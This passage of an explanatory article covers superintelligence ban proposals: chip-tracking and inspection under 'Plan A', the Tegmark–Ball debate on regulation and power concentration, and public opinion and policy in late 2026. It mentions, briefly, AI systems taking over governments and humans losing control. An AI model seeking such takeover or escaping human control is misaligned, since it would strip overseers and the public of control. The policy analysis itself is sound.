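Plan A also relies on finding chips, but to enforce a ceiling that rises over time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the US and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and sales records could help investigators trace the rest. Each country would then send auditors to the other's data centres. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop.

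The remaining 1.5% could still be a lot of computing power. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, 1.5% would be 300,000. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000, so hiding them all would take at least 30 smaller sites. But a single site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just over a day. It would need about three years to reach 10²⁷, so small hidden sites are a much greater threat to a low cap than to a high one.

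The AI Futures Project calculates that a country secretly using 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This is one reason Plan A doesn't wait longer. The estimate depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If they kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then after just under four years the hidden chips could do as much as all the world's chips could when the deal began. A secret project working alone would probably improve its methods more slowly, since it would have fewer researchers and less computing power for experiments. But Plan A leaves almost all AI research open to view, so the project could also use everyone else's discoveries.

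Better chips would also limit how long a deal could last, because small groups could then train dangerous AI and inspectors couldn't find them all. Astral Codex Ten says that stopping progress in chips completely might require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth. MIRI's proposed research ban is meant to delay that progress and could make a halt last longer, but it would give governments control over what scientists study and publish.

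### The case against a ban

Tegmark's opponent in the debate was Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan. Ball told Wiblin, a podcast host, that some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years. But he thinks democratic governments should mostly react to problems as they arise.

Ball's first objection is that nobody can define superintelligence in a way that keeps a ban from covering things people want. In practice, he argued, a ban would mean choosing some future version of GPT and declaring it too frightening. He gave the example of an AI system that solves the open problems of mathematics, speeds up science, and is better than anyone at law and programming. He expected such a system by about 2030 and didn't consider it inherently dangerous. AI has since solved many famous mathematical problems without anyone losing control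 of it, which gives his example some support.

Tegmark replied that the law doesn't need a definition. He said it could list unacceptable harms and require companies to show independent experts that the risk was low enough, as drug makers do. He used thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, to explain why regulators should ask about harms in general instead of banning one kind of harm. He wrongly said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The US regulator had refused to approve it, which supports his case for testing before release.

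Ball answered that a company can't prove a negative. Aviation regulators check an aircraft's parts against standards built on long experience, and nobody has comparable standards for a general system. He also feared that a regulator would use the power to refuse approval for other purposes, such as protecting jobs. Tegmark suggested starting with one requirement, a quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the government. Their views were fairly close here, because Ball had said he wouldn't worry much about the result if judges voted only on whether a model was likely to take over the world. But he doubted that politicians would keep the question that narrow.

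Tegmark's version avoids the problem of definition, but it could still amount to a ban. Nobody has yet produced a convincing estimate of how likely a powerful general agent is to fail. If regulators insisted on one, companies could release few such systems until the science improved, while AlphaFold would pass easily. Tegmark wants this result, but regulators would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and Ball's worries about their power would remain.

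His other main objection is that a ban would concentrate power. He argued that researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so governments would have to let some group do so, and that group would have a monopoly. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled a system powerful enough to defeat other countries could also use it to stage a coup at home.

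These replies show that racing could concentrate power even more, but the limits would still concentrate it. Under the MIRI draft, two governments would decide who may train powerful AI. One possible condition for ending the halt is a single, globally monitored development project, which is very close to what Ball fears. Plan A would concentrate power less, since competing companies would still train the models, but it would also give the US and China joint control of the ceiling.

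A ban in only one country is even harder to defend. At the start of *Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's rebroadcast of the debate, a host who had signed a call for prohibition admitted that acting alone would carry real competitive risks.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments did nothing. Ball put the chance of doom at about 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made up the figure on the spot. In the example with two rivals, each side would build if it accepted Ball's figure and stop if it accepted Tegmark's. Evidence that changes leaders' estimate of the risk might therefore help an agreement more than better wording would.

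### Policy and public opinion in late 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until the public strongly supported development and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done "safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Cognitive Revolution reports that the head of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, also signed. Tegmark said the institute had deliberately kept the wording vague, to build political will first and leave the details to experts.

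The institute also sponsored a poll. Roussel and colleagues report that 64% of Americans in it believed superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and they say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported this finding. Tegmark said in the debate that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The two claims are compatible, because someone could oppose a race and still want companies to develop superintelligence slowly under regulation. But only the 64% figure comes close to measuring support for the prohibition. Neither figure measures how many people would choose tools over superintelligence if they expected cures to take longer, or if they thought China would go ahead anyway.

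Governments have done much less than the statement asks. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has rules for general-purpose AI as well as for particular risky uses, so it already makes a legal distinction similar to the one between general and narrow systems. Aguirre objects that the Act doesn't prohibit developing AGI or superintelligence and exempts military AI.

In November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Later that month the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime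 Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The US and China belong to the G20, but the proposal does not include a capability ceiling.
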